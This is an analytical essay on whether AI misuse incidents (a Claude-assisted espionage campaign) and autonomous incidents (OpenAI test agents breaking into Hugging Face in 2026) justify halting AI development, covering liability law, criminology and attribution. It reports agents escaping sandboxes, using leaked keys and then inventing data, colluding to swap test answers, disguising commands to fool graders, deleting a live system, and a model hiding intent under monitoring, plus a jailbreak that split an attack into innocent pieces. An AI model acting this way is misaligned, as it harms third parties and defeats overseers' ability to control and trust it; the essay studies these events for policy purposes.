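Krueger thought that most existential risk from AI is "structural", a term that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) to complement accident and misuse. They argued that those two categories focus on the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, which leads policymakers to try to change that person or fix that system. But if incentives that act on everybody produced the incident, changing one participant leaves the risk about the same. They compared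 this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that more skilled engineers might have helped, but that the pressure would have remained.

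OpenAI had also switched off safeguards before the July break-in, though its stated reason was to measure what the models could do. A structural explanation of the two AI incidents would therefore focus on the earlier decision to build agents that can work for hours without supervision. Several companies are competing to build such agents, and a company that declines loses customers to the others. The same competition could produce both a model that spies find useful and a model that breaks out of its test.

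If the structural view is right, both kinds of incident have the same underlying cause and should count equally. They would count toward an industry-wide halt rather than a pause at one company, which would leave the competition in place. But the view can explain almost any incident, so it gives little guidance on when one is serious enough to act on. As Shah remarked in reply to Krueger, the word "structural" can also suggest that nobody in particular did anything wrong.

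### One skill, two uses

Another argument for equal treatment is that both kinds of incident show that a model has a dangerous skill. A model that can break into a network for a spy could use the same skills on its own, and vice versa. A misuse incident can therefore raise someone's estimate of the danger even if it leaves their view of alignment unchanged.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post written after the July break-in at Hugging Face, quotes a commentator called vogel. Vogel thought break-outs during hacking tests were evidence about misuse, because a hacker who got past a model's safeguards could have it do the same thing on purpose. But vogel didn't think the break-outs showed that models want to hack anyone, and compared the tests to locking someone in a liquor store and then pointing out that they are a violent drunk. If vogel is right, the July break-in supports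 halting mainly because of what a person could do with such agents. Someone who thinks only autonomous misbehavior justifies a halt would then have to explain why the break-in counts and a spy's successful use of the same skill does not.

The two kinds of incident don't show quite the same skill, though. GTG-1002's operators built a framework around Claude, approved its major steps and checked its claims, some of which were false. The July agents had nobody to help them. A model that can attack a company by itself can presumably also do so with help, but the reverse may not hold.

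The size of this gap is important, and two participants in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI disagreed about it. One favored a conditional pause, under which a developer would have to stop making its models more capable once standard tests showed that they had reached a set level of risk, and could continue only after showing that the harm would not happen. The other wanted to ban very large models until an international regulatory system was in place.

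The supporter of the ban doubted that anyone could build a general AI system powerful enough for misuse but too weak to risk an uncontrolled takeoff, in which AI improves too fast for people to keep control of it. That writer called the danger of misuse "exactly the same thing" as greater general capability. The supporter of the conditional pause thought the two threats were very different. A model helping a criminal doesn't need to hide what it is doing, so it can reason openly about how to cause harm. It also gets help from people, and might, for example, design a biological weapon but need a person to have it made and release it. The same writer accepted that models might learn to hide their actions and work without human help at the same time as they became dangerous in criminals' hands, but doubted it.

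The July break-in is some evidence for both of them. Agents did serious damage without anything like a takeoff, so there is at least some gap between the two levels of danger. But neither obstacle held the agents back much. They didn't have to hide, because nobody with the authority to stop them had understood what the message board was, and they didn't need people's help, because hundreds of agents helped one another. The obstacles are probably larger for biological weapons, which someone has to make physically.

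If the supporter of the ban is right that misuse and loss of control become dangers at about the same time, it hardly matters which one a halt is meant to prevent. If the other writer is right, some models are dangerous when criminals use them but not on their own, and controlling access to those models could be enough.

### What a manufacturer has to expect

Courts have long had to decide how much to blame a company when someone else misuses its product. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes three kinds of defect in US law: manufacturing defects, which affect items that were made incorrectly; design defects, which affect the whole product line; and warning defects, which are inadequate instructions or warnings. Courts often test for a design defect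 by asking whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer, practical and affordable. A jailbreak that works on every copy of a model looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

A manufacturer can be liable for harm even when the customer misused the product, if it could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes, even though nobody buys a car in order to crash it. The limits of foreseeable misuse are vague. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, courts accept that almost anything looks foreseeable in retrospect, so they exclude what one court called "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". Courts have also disagreed with each other about similar conduct.

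When someone commits a deliberate crime, a defendant accused of carelessness can argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation between that carelessness and the harm. US courts generally reject this defense when the crime was the risk that the defendant should have guarded against. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord had let security lapse despite knowing about earlier crimes in the building.

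*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this reasoning to jailbreaks. The paper would let a developer argue that a user's jailbreak broke the chain of causation only if the jailbreak was sophisticated, since otherwise developers could build weak safeguards and then use the jailbreak as an excuse. The GTG-1002 case would be hard to decide under this rule because the attackers combined a simple lie, that they worked for a security firm, with the more skilled technique of splitting the attack into innocent-looking pieces. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an older article, discusses Tesla's attempt to blame a driver for a fatal autopilot crash in 2016 and expects such interventions to reduce a developer's liability without eliminating it.

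Autonomous misbehavior can be harder to fit into the law than misuse. Victims often have to sue for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), and a defendant is liable only if the injury was a foreseeable result (Abungu, 2026). Any developer can foresee that criminals will try to use its model, but AI systems can cause harm in ways that no person specifically foresaw. Since July 2026, though, developers would have trouble arguing that they could not foresee a break-out.

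California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, such as a spy. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's announcement of the law, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented it as a way to hold companies accountable after chatbots had coaxed children into self-harm.

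Product liability also requires that a product has reached the market. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law is a better foundation for AI because it also covers models a developer uses only internally, stolen models, and careless decisions to give people access to dangerous models. The research model behind most of the July attack was never for sale, so Hugging Face would have a stronger claim in negligence than in product liability. Claude was a commercial product when GTG-1002 used it, but courts have not clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

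Ramakrishnan would still treat the two kinds of incident differently in one respect. If a model clearly malfunctions, or does something that would be a crime if a person did it, he thinks the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) also distinguishes between pure tool use, planning that the person and the system do together, and autonomous drift, in which the system departs from what its user chose. Legal scholars have mostly concluded that developers can be responsible for both misuse and autonomous misbehavior, but that the victim may have to prove different things in each case.

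### Misuse as the better reason to stop

A stronger version of the view is that misuse is the better ground for a halt. Researchers may eventually find a way to make models reliably do what their developers intend, and one fix would cover every copy of a model. But some users will always want to do harm, so a developer that releases a model capable of helping them can be sure that someone will try to misuse it.

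Even a small chance of catastrophe adds up when many people keep trying to cause one. Suppose 20 people want to use a model to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of getting past its safeguards and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, in the first year and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, over ten years. These figures are only illustrative, and real attempts are not independent, because criminals share methods and developers learn from failed attacks.

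In the 2023 debate, the supporter of the conditional pause argued that it is much easier to tell whether a model can be misused than whether it is misaligned. A tester can ask a model for help with an attack and see how good the help is, but a misaligned model may behave well while people are watching. The supporter also asked why someone who considered misuse the more urgent danger didn't simply call for a ban on models that pose great misuse risks.

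But the certainty that bad users exist makes it hard to say when a halt should end. A halt over misalignment could end once researchers had a method that worked, but there will always be bad people, so supporters of a halt over misuse have to choose some other condition, such as safeguards or defenses that meet a set standard. In the example above, better safeguards that cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent per year would reduce the ten-year risk from 87 to 18 percent. Much of the danger therefore depends on how good the safeguards are, and a developer can improve them while it continues training.

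A developer that worries mainly about misuse and considers itself more responsible than its competitors may also decide to move faster so that it builds powerful AI first. That reasoning fails if the main danger is that nobody can control the model, because then it matters much less who builds it.

### Equal harm and unequal remedies

The best reply to this view is that two harms can be equally bad and still call for different responses. Hospitals take a death from infection as seriously as a death from surgical error, but they retrain the surgeon only after the error. Someone can likewise give the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in equal weight and still conclude that a training pause would have helped with only one of them. This was zeshen's point about guns, and Krueger's answer that AI is different from guns doesn't really address it.

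Product liability law also supports the reply. When a court finds a design defect, it usually finds that the manufacturer should have built the product differently, not that it should have stopped building it. Under the same standard, whether an AI developer should halt would depend on whether it had a reasonable alternative. After GTG-1002, Anthropic could ban accounts and improve its detection. OpenAI arguably had an alternative too, since it could have run its tests under the safeguards it used for customers. By that standard, neither incident required a halt by itself, so treating them equally does not necessarily support one.

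People who count all harm equally can accept this and still keep part of their view, that harm above a certain size should always force a developer to act, whoever directed it. The developer would then decide which action to take. They can also argue that the alternatives to a halt have to work in practice. If developers kept banning attackers and the attackers kept coming back with more capable models, each failure would strengthen the case for halting over misuse, even if no model ever disobeyed its operator.

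## The view that neither kind shows a fault in the technology

Some people go further and think neither incident shows a fault in the technology. In their view, spies abused a working product in September 2025, and OpenAI ran a careless test in July 2026. They see both as failures by people and organizations, who can correct them while development continues.

For misuse, the argument starts from the fact that most useful software has harmful uses. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. The GTG-1002 operators asked Claude for much the same work that a security tester might request, and the harm came from who was asking and why. Anyone who would stop building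 models over such misuse has to explain why the makers of the ordinary hacking tools used in the same campaign should continue.

Autonomous misbehavior is the harder half, because there is no spy to blame.

### The objection to "rogue"

Many headlines described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called this an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, thought such language suited the companies, because human responsibility for the agents fades if the public believes they act on their own. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agreed, and said in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that could have "perfectly prevented" the break-in.

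*Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, lists the human decisions involved. OpenAI switched off safeguards, left a gap in the sandbox, and didn't monitor what the agents did. It also gave them no way to quit a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. About 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

Salvaggio also objected to treating 1,200 agents as 1,200 individuals. He wrote that running 1,000 copies of one model can mean 1,000 chances to catch a mistake or one mistake made 1,000 times. In the second case, the agents' cooperation looks more like one set of trained habits repeating itself than a conspiracy.

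The critics are right that OpenAI was responsible, but people who use the word "rogue" can accept that too. Software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out that OpenAI would be just as responsible if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, and that no one would have to deny the interns were human to say so. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that it is "extremely hard" to describe the incident without using human terms.

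Rejecting the metaphor also doesn't settle whether to slow AI development. Neuroscientist Anil Seth told Axios that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. But water can still flood a town, and engineers who can't predict its path would be wise not to release more. Moody's own headline reported that increasingly concerned researchers were calling for a slowdown.

### Blocked routes and open doors

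Lemieux and Abouzeid give the most detailed account of how organizations produce such incidents. They start with the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that when people feel more pressure to reach a goal than to use legitimate means, some "innovate" by finding means of their own. Later criminologists added that illegitimate means must also be available.

The AI incidents of 2026 follow this sequence. In May, an internal OpenAI model had to find earnings data for a county. When ordinary methods failed, it tried disposable email addresses, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, and logged in with one. When that failed too, it supplied nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website.

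Lemieux and Abouzeid regard a blocked agent's first departure from the permitted route as neutral, since the agent might simply stop and report the problem. Whether harm follows depends on the means the agent uses and the controls around it. They analyze those controls with routine activity theory, which holds that crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions of the theory added handlers, who control the offender, and place managers, who control the setting. In July 2026, the guardian, handler and place manager roles all failed.

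| Role | Who held it | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | OpenAI | Nobody monitored the agents' written reasoning | Monitoring, and authority to stop a run |
| Place manager | OpenAI | The package store could reach the internet | Isolation that staff have verified |
| Guardian | Hugging Face | Its security system linked the early signals but did not call out the on-call team | Better escalation of alerts |

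OpenAI reported that its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

Merton's theory also suggests that developers should give agents tasks they can complete, or a permitted way to give up, and that the grading program should reward an agent for identifying a broken task. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely. Lemieux and Abouzeid also recommend that instructions state which systems an agent may touch, and that internal tests use the same safeguards as products. Staff need the authority to stop a run, and OpenAI now requires them to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

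Closing one route can push agents toward another, as when OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within days of losing it. Monitoring can also backfire. In one experiment, researchers penalized a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. Citing this result, Lemieux and Abouzeid want developers to keep monitoring separate from the rewards used in training.

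None of these remedies requires a halt to development. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign most of the responsibility for prevention to developers and none to the AI system, and they read the 2026 record as evidence that containment failed.

Their study covers only half of the view, though, because they excluded human-directed misuse from their data. The theory would still fit GTG-1002 easily, since criminologists devised it to explain human crime.

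They also rate the fit with Merton's theory as only "partial", because nobody has compared agents on blocked and feasible tasks under identical safeguards, and a task that no model has solved may still be possible. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), faulty instructions left some agents with no permitted solution, but others behaved the same way with correct instructions. Developers can also change their explanations, as Anthropic did after first attributing its incidents mainly to the test setup.

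Routine activity theory assumes a supply of likely offenders and explains crime by opportunity. It can show that better controls would have prevented the break-in, but it can't show that the model wasn't at fault, because it doesn't cover what was wrong with the offender.

### The case for continuing

One argument for continuing AI development is that people learn from accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a think-tank commentary, compares the July break-in to the Morris worm of 1988. A Cornell graduate student released a self-copying program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another's phone numbers contained it. Within weeks, the US announced its first Computer Emergency Response Team, and people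 kept building the internet.

The commentary considers an accident of this kind valuable because a malicious attacker would not have explained its methods afterwards. It warns that banning whole categories of experiments, without building the capacity to respond when an experiment escapes, could stifle progress and leave people no safer.

Defenders also need capable models. Schneier (2026, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*) thought, like Anthropic after GTG-1002, that the same skills serve attack and defense. He added that newer models will attack software that older models wrote. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyze the break-in because restrictions on hacking-related work kept it from using OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the Trump administration had required those restrictions as a condition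 of release. This example is stronger evidence against tight access controls than against a training pause.

A better argument against a pause is that a developer that halts alone could lose its lead. Schneier, a security technologist, put the American companies' lead at a few months at most, and noted that anyone can download Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a developer with a four-month lead stopped for a year while its rivals kept their pace, it would restart eight months behind, and the new leader might be less careful.

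That reasoning applies to a halt by one company or one country. If every leading developer stopped, attackers would not get stronger models either, and defenders would need them less. Schneier objects to a worldwide halt on practical grounds, saying global regulation "feels like an impossible prospect". It is also unclear whether the most careful developers are ahead now, since the break-in happened at one of the leaders.

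Over the summer, the US government moved toward supporting continued AI development. In July, Semafor reported that President Trump had floated further controls on AI development, while more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "buy time". In September the administration refused to put on the "brakes". A national halt would bind only American developers, so anyone who accepts Schneier's argument has a reason to oppose one.

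### When several developers make the same mistake

Carelessness at one company is a reason to fix that company, but Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. In AISI's tests, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tested models without the safeguards used in products, though AISI did so deliberately.

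Similar mistakes at several capable organizations suggest a common structural cause of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. A rule that slows all of them removes the disadvantage of acting alone, even if the fault lies entirely in how the companies work.

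Governments have halted research before without blaming the thing under study. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) likened the AI break-outs to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In 2014, after US federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause covered careful laboratories as well as careless ones, and lasted about three years while officials wrote new rules for reviewing such work. But it applied only to federal funding, so researchers elsewhere could continue.

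Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way toward this reply. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy interventions. By "normal" they meant something like electricity, which changed the world but remained a tool. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026), they still regarded the events of that summer as mainly a security failure, and wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves to be a key way of controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

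### Safe only behind perfect walls

Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had been doing it for years. He said the change was in the models' capability. If the same practice was harmless with weaker models and dangerous with stronger ones, the practice alone can't explain the danger.

Not everyone accepts that the models had shown a new capability. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believed that a freely available model from 2025 could break out in the same way with the right software around it, and that the incident surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If he is right, OpenAI looks worse, but the technology looks no safer, because older models also need strong containment.

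Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents, and each independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, the developer would need to cut each agent's chance to about 1 in 3 million. Real agents aren't independent, since copies of one model tend to find the same gap and can tell one another about it. But a break-out may not cause harm if a monitor catches it quickly.

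Ordinary software fails too, but usually by freezing or crashing. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier observed that AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways their users don't want. He thinks this will always be possible, because people can never fully specify a goal in ordinary language. So Schneier does find a fault in the technology, but he opposes a pause because he doubts it would help.

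Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that control can keep pace with better models if companies and governments invest enough in it. They also say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, so their optimism depends on that investment.

The Foundation for American Innovation took the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex and closely connected that accidents will happen even under flawless management. Perrow concluded that society should redesign or abandon some technologies, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power. The foundation answers that society can decide that living with the accidents is less harmful than rebuilding the technology. That was a sensible choice after the Morris worm. Whether it is sensible for AI depends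 on the accidents staying minor, and the foundation itself expects swarms built for attack to be far more dangerous than OpenAI's agents.

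## Can investigators tell a directed attack from an autonomous one?

Anyone who would halt development only for autonomous misbehavior needs investigators to determine, soon after the damage, whether a person ordered it. Hugging Face's staff could not do this when the company announced its break-in on July 16, 2026. They had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and they could reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. But they did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

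### Who did it, and why

For each incident, Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rated their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions (actor attribution) and their confidence in the stated reason (causal explanation). They rated causal explanation high only when a controlled comparison or an independent source supported the reason.

Their list has 16 entries, some of which cover several incidents. They rated actor attribution high for 13 entries. They rated the causal explanation low for eight of the 16, medium for seven and high for only one, an academic experiment in which AI pricing agents ended up charging more than a competitive market would allow.

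For the Hugging Face break-in, they rated the attribution high but the explanation medium, because investigators still disagree about whether the agents were seeking the test's solutions or trying to learn how the grading program worked. OpenAI later reported that most of the agents already had the correct secret string and wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it.

Nobody doubted that Claude had carried out the actions in Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic at first blamed the test setup, partly because its models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in favor of continuing.

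A halt rule that required a well-supported explanation of a model's behavior would hardly ever apply in time. A rule that required only identifying who acted would have a better chance, though the 13 high ratings make identification look easier than it is. In all 13 entries, a developer, a government institute or a research team was running the agents and had the records. The only agent on the list deployed in the ordinary way got a low rating.

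Lemieux and Abouzeid left out human-directed misuse, so they never had to tell the two kinds of incident apart. An agent carried out most of the GTG-1002 intrusions too, so proving that software performed the actions isn't enough to classify an incident. Investigators also have to find out what the people running it had asked for.

### When a person and a model both played a part

In the espionage campaign, people set a harmful goal and Claude worked out most of the steps. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work drew objections within days. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The report listed none of the technical indicators,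 such as internet addresses, that would have let other companies search for the same intruder.

Anthropic corrected one figure the day after publication. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second, not thousands per second as first written. The company kept the estimate of 80 to 90 percent.

The dispute over how much Claude did matters a lot for forecasting what the next model will let a spy do, but much less for classifying the incident. If Claude did less than Anthropic claimed, the campaign was even more clearly directed by humans. The classification depends on Anthropic's finding that people gave the orders, which Anthropic based on conversations and account records that outsiders could not inspect.

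A model can also exceed a harmless goal set by a person. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both accounts could be right, since someone gave the agent too much access and the agent used it.

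Old instructions can also make it harder to tell the two apart. An Anthropic employee's agent started several sub-agents with instructions left over from earlier work that let them skip permission checks. One of them deleted other jobs, probably by accident. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated the attribution only medium. In the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agent that invented fake identities to get malicious code approved had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people. Since the testers didn't intend the deception, it counts as autonomous misbehavior under the definitions used here. But vague limits make it harder to prove that an operator didn't intend the misbehavior, and a dishonest operator could leave them vague on purpose.

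A third mixture arises when an outsider takes over someone else's agent. In August 2025, attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular toolkit for programmers, and used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords. A victim checking the records would have found their own assistant, running under their own account, going through their files. The person running the agent didn't intend the harm, but the attacker did and used the model to cause it. Human-directed misuse is a better label than autonomous misbehavior here because the attack ends when somebody shuts the attacker out. The hijacker could also be another AI agent. In the UK tests, some agents planted instructions for other automated systems to follow.

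The two are hardest to tell apart when nobody can identify the agent's operator. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents on one's own computer, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After one of the project's maintainers closed the request, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

A maintainer can't tell from a post whether the agent decided to write it or its owner ordered it. The operator later came forward anonymously, but Lemieux and Abouzeid still rated both the attribution and the explanation low. An anonymous account is hard to check, and an operator accused of harassment has an obvious reason to blame the software. The agent's instructions and logs on the operator's computer could show who decided to write the post. If the agent used a company's model over the internet, that company may also have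 a record of the requests. If it used open weights, the operator may have the only records.

### Which records settle it

The victim's logs are good evidence of what happened but not of who intended it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observed that the techniques used at Hugging Face were familiar and that the new element was the speed and autonomy of the operator, whether human or model. Speed shows that software was involved, but that was also true of GTG-1002, where humans directed the attack.

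Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. On July 20, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside storage account the agents had been using. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. None of these matches depended on what any agent had written about its reasons. Because OpenAI also had the task instructions, it could then say that nobody had ordered the attack.

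For weeks, others had to rely on OpenAI's account for much of this. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions. On July 27, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stated flatly that no human had directed the attack. The outside investigators did not arrive at OpenAI until July 29.

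Wijk and colleagues eventually had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote no more than thirty excerpts. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they hadn't seen before publication. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who needs the developer's permission is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to the records.

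Some of the records were also false. The agents believed that the grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command as another. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about 100 agents did this, mostly on a small scale, and the investigators found no evidence that any had managed to edit a transcript afterwards. This falsification was too limited to cast doubt on who attacked Hugging Face, but it is a reason to prefer evidence that the agents don't write themselves, such as network records and the victim's logs.

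### What outsiders can find on their own

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, Bollinger and colleagues published a study of how well open sources could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. The 14 specialists they interviewed thought the most useful outside clues were an agent doing far more than its task required and an agent applying great skill to a trivial goal. The July agents fit the second clue almost perfectly, but Hugging Face couldn't recognize it because it didn't know their goal. The specialists put less trust in round-the-clock activity, which people can easily imitate. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that investigators cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone, because companies hold much of the most revealing data, including the internal records of what a model did.

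Two discoveries that September showed how much outsiders could learn anyway. The first was a German wiki where AI agents had been swapping test answers and discussing how to escape their restrictions. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Fortune, 2026), but anyone can choose such a name. The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI knew about the wiki in June, well before the public did. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* noted that the researchers had only the posts, so they could not fully understand what the agents had done.

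The second discovery came from Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI oversight. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a service that visits web addresses and checks them for threats. AI agents had been using the service to reach parts of the internet that were closed to them. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, the earliest from November 2025. They were more confident about the activity from March 6, 2026 onward.

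Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that agents had also tried three times, without success, to break into sites they were getting data from. In late May, agents were trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library. When ordinary requests failed, they sent seven more that tested the site for security flaws. Two days later, an agent sent twelve such requests to Data USA, a public source of education statistics. In June, agents looking for medicines data met a barrier on the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then found the same public file on a server that the institute used for testing.

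Cable and colleagues linked "at least some" of this activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. Lemieux and Abouzeid count two of the three cases as attributed, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. This evidence is weaker than matching credentials, but gathering it did not require OpenAI's cooperation. The finding that no person directed the agents is also an inference, though a reasonable one, since a human hacker would have little reason to attack a library for a photograph or a statistics site for data it gives away.

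A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, for which they also used a Portuguese web archive. They found two more failed attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national library and archives. They wrote only that agents "appear" to have been responsible, and they found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information.

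Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public government files (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). The agent entered a Medicare statistics portal, which contained no individual medical records, on June 18. Public archives had revealed several failed attempts, but according to Mint, Australian officials learned of the successful entry on September 10, when OpenAI told them.

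### How long the finding took

| Incident | Who named the actor | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, from its own records | About ten days from detection; public two months later |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing records | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| German wiki | Outside researchers, from public posts | More than three months |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | Twelve weeks until it told the government |
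| Two of the three Transluce cases | Cable and colleagues, from public records | Three to four months |
| Matplotlib post | The operator, anonymously | No confident finding after seven months |

The finding came fastest when a developer examined its own systems. At OpenAI, most of the nine days passed before anyone looked for a connection.

A rule requiring attribution before a halt could not have stopped the July attack, which ended at least a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. At best, it could have prevented later harm, and the delay did allow further harm. On July 19, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package store.

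To pause training at one company, a government also has to know which company is responsible. From July 16 to July 20, a government that presumed every unexplained AI attack to be autonomous would still not have known whom to stop. To be sure of stopping the right developer, it would have had to halt all the leading ones. A four-day halt might be tolerable, but one lasting the three or four months it took to trace the data probes would not. If the government had presumed misuse instead, as Hugging Face's first guesses implied, it would have looked for a criminal customer while the agents' developer carried on.

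Another option is to begin with steps that don't depend on the answer. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a law requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would contain the harm before investigating the cause, and it would have access to the model and the power to require changes. Ortega modeled this on existing rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write down its argument that the model is safe, and anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Developers could therefore report an incident without knowing whether a person or the model was responsible.

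The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the research model that led the July attack. Ortega noted that developers could in principle write the same kind of safety argument for models they use internally.

Containment within a day can mean ending a test run, freezing an account or preserving logs. A months-long pause is harder to justify on a provisional finding, and the company with the best evidence may also have the most to lose from a pause. OpenAI shut down its research model five days after making the link, a month before the outside investigators published anything. A less willing developer could have used that month to argue that the cause was still unclear.

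## Does unauthorized behavior come from the model or from its test environment?

A developer can usually blame an incident on its own test. In the summer of 2026, the tests included tasks that no model had solved, the sandboxes had gaps, and the models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. If those conditions explain the break-ins, developers can fix their tests and continue development. But if the models already tended to behave this way, a better sandbox protects outsiders only until a model finds another gap.

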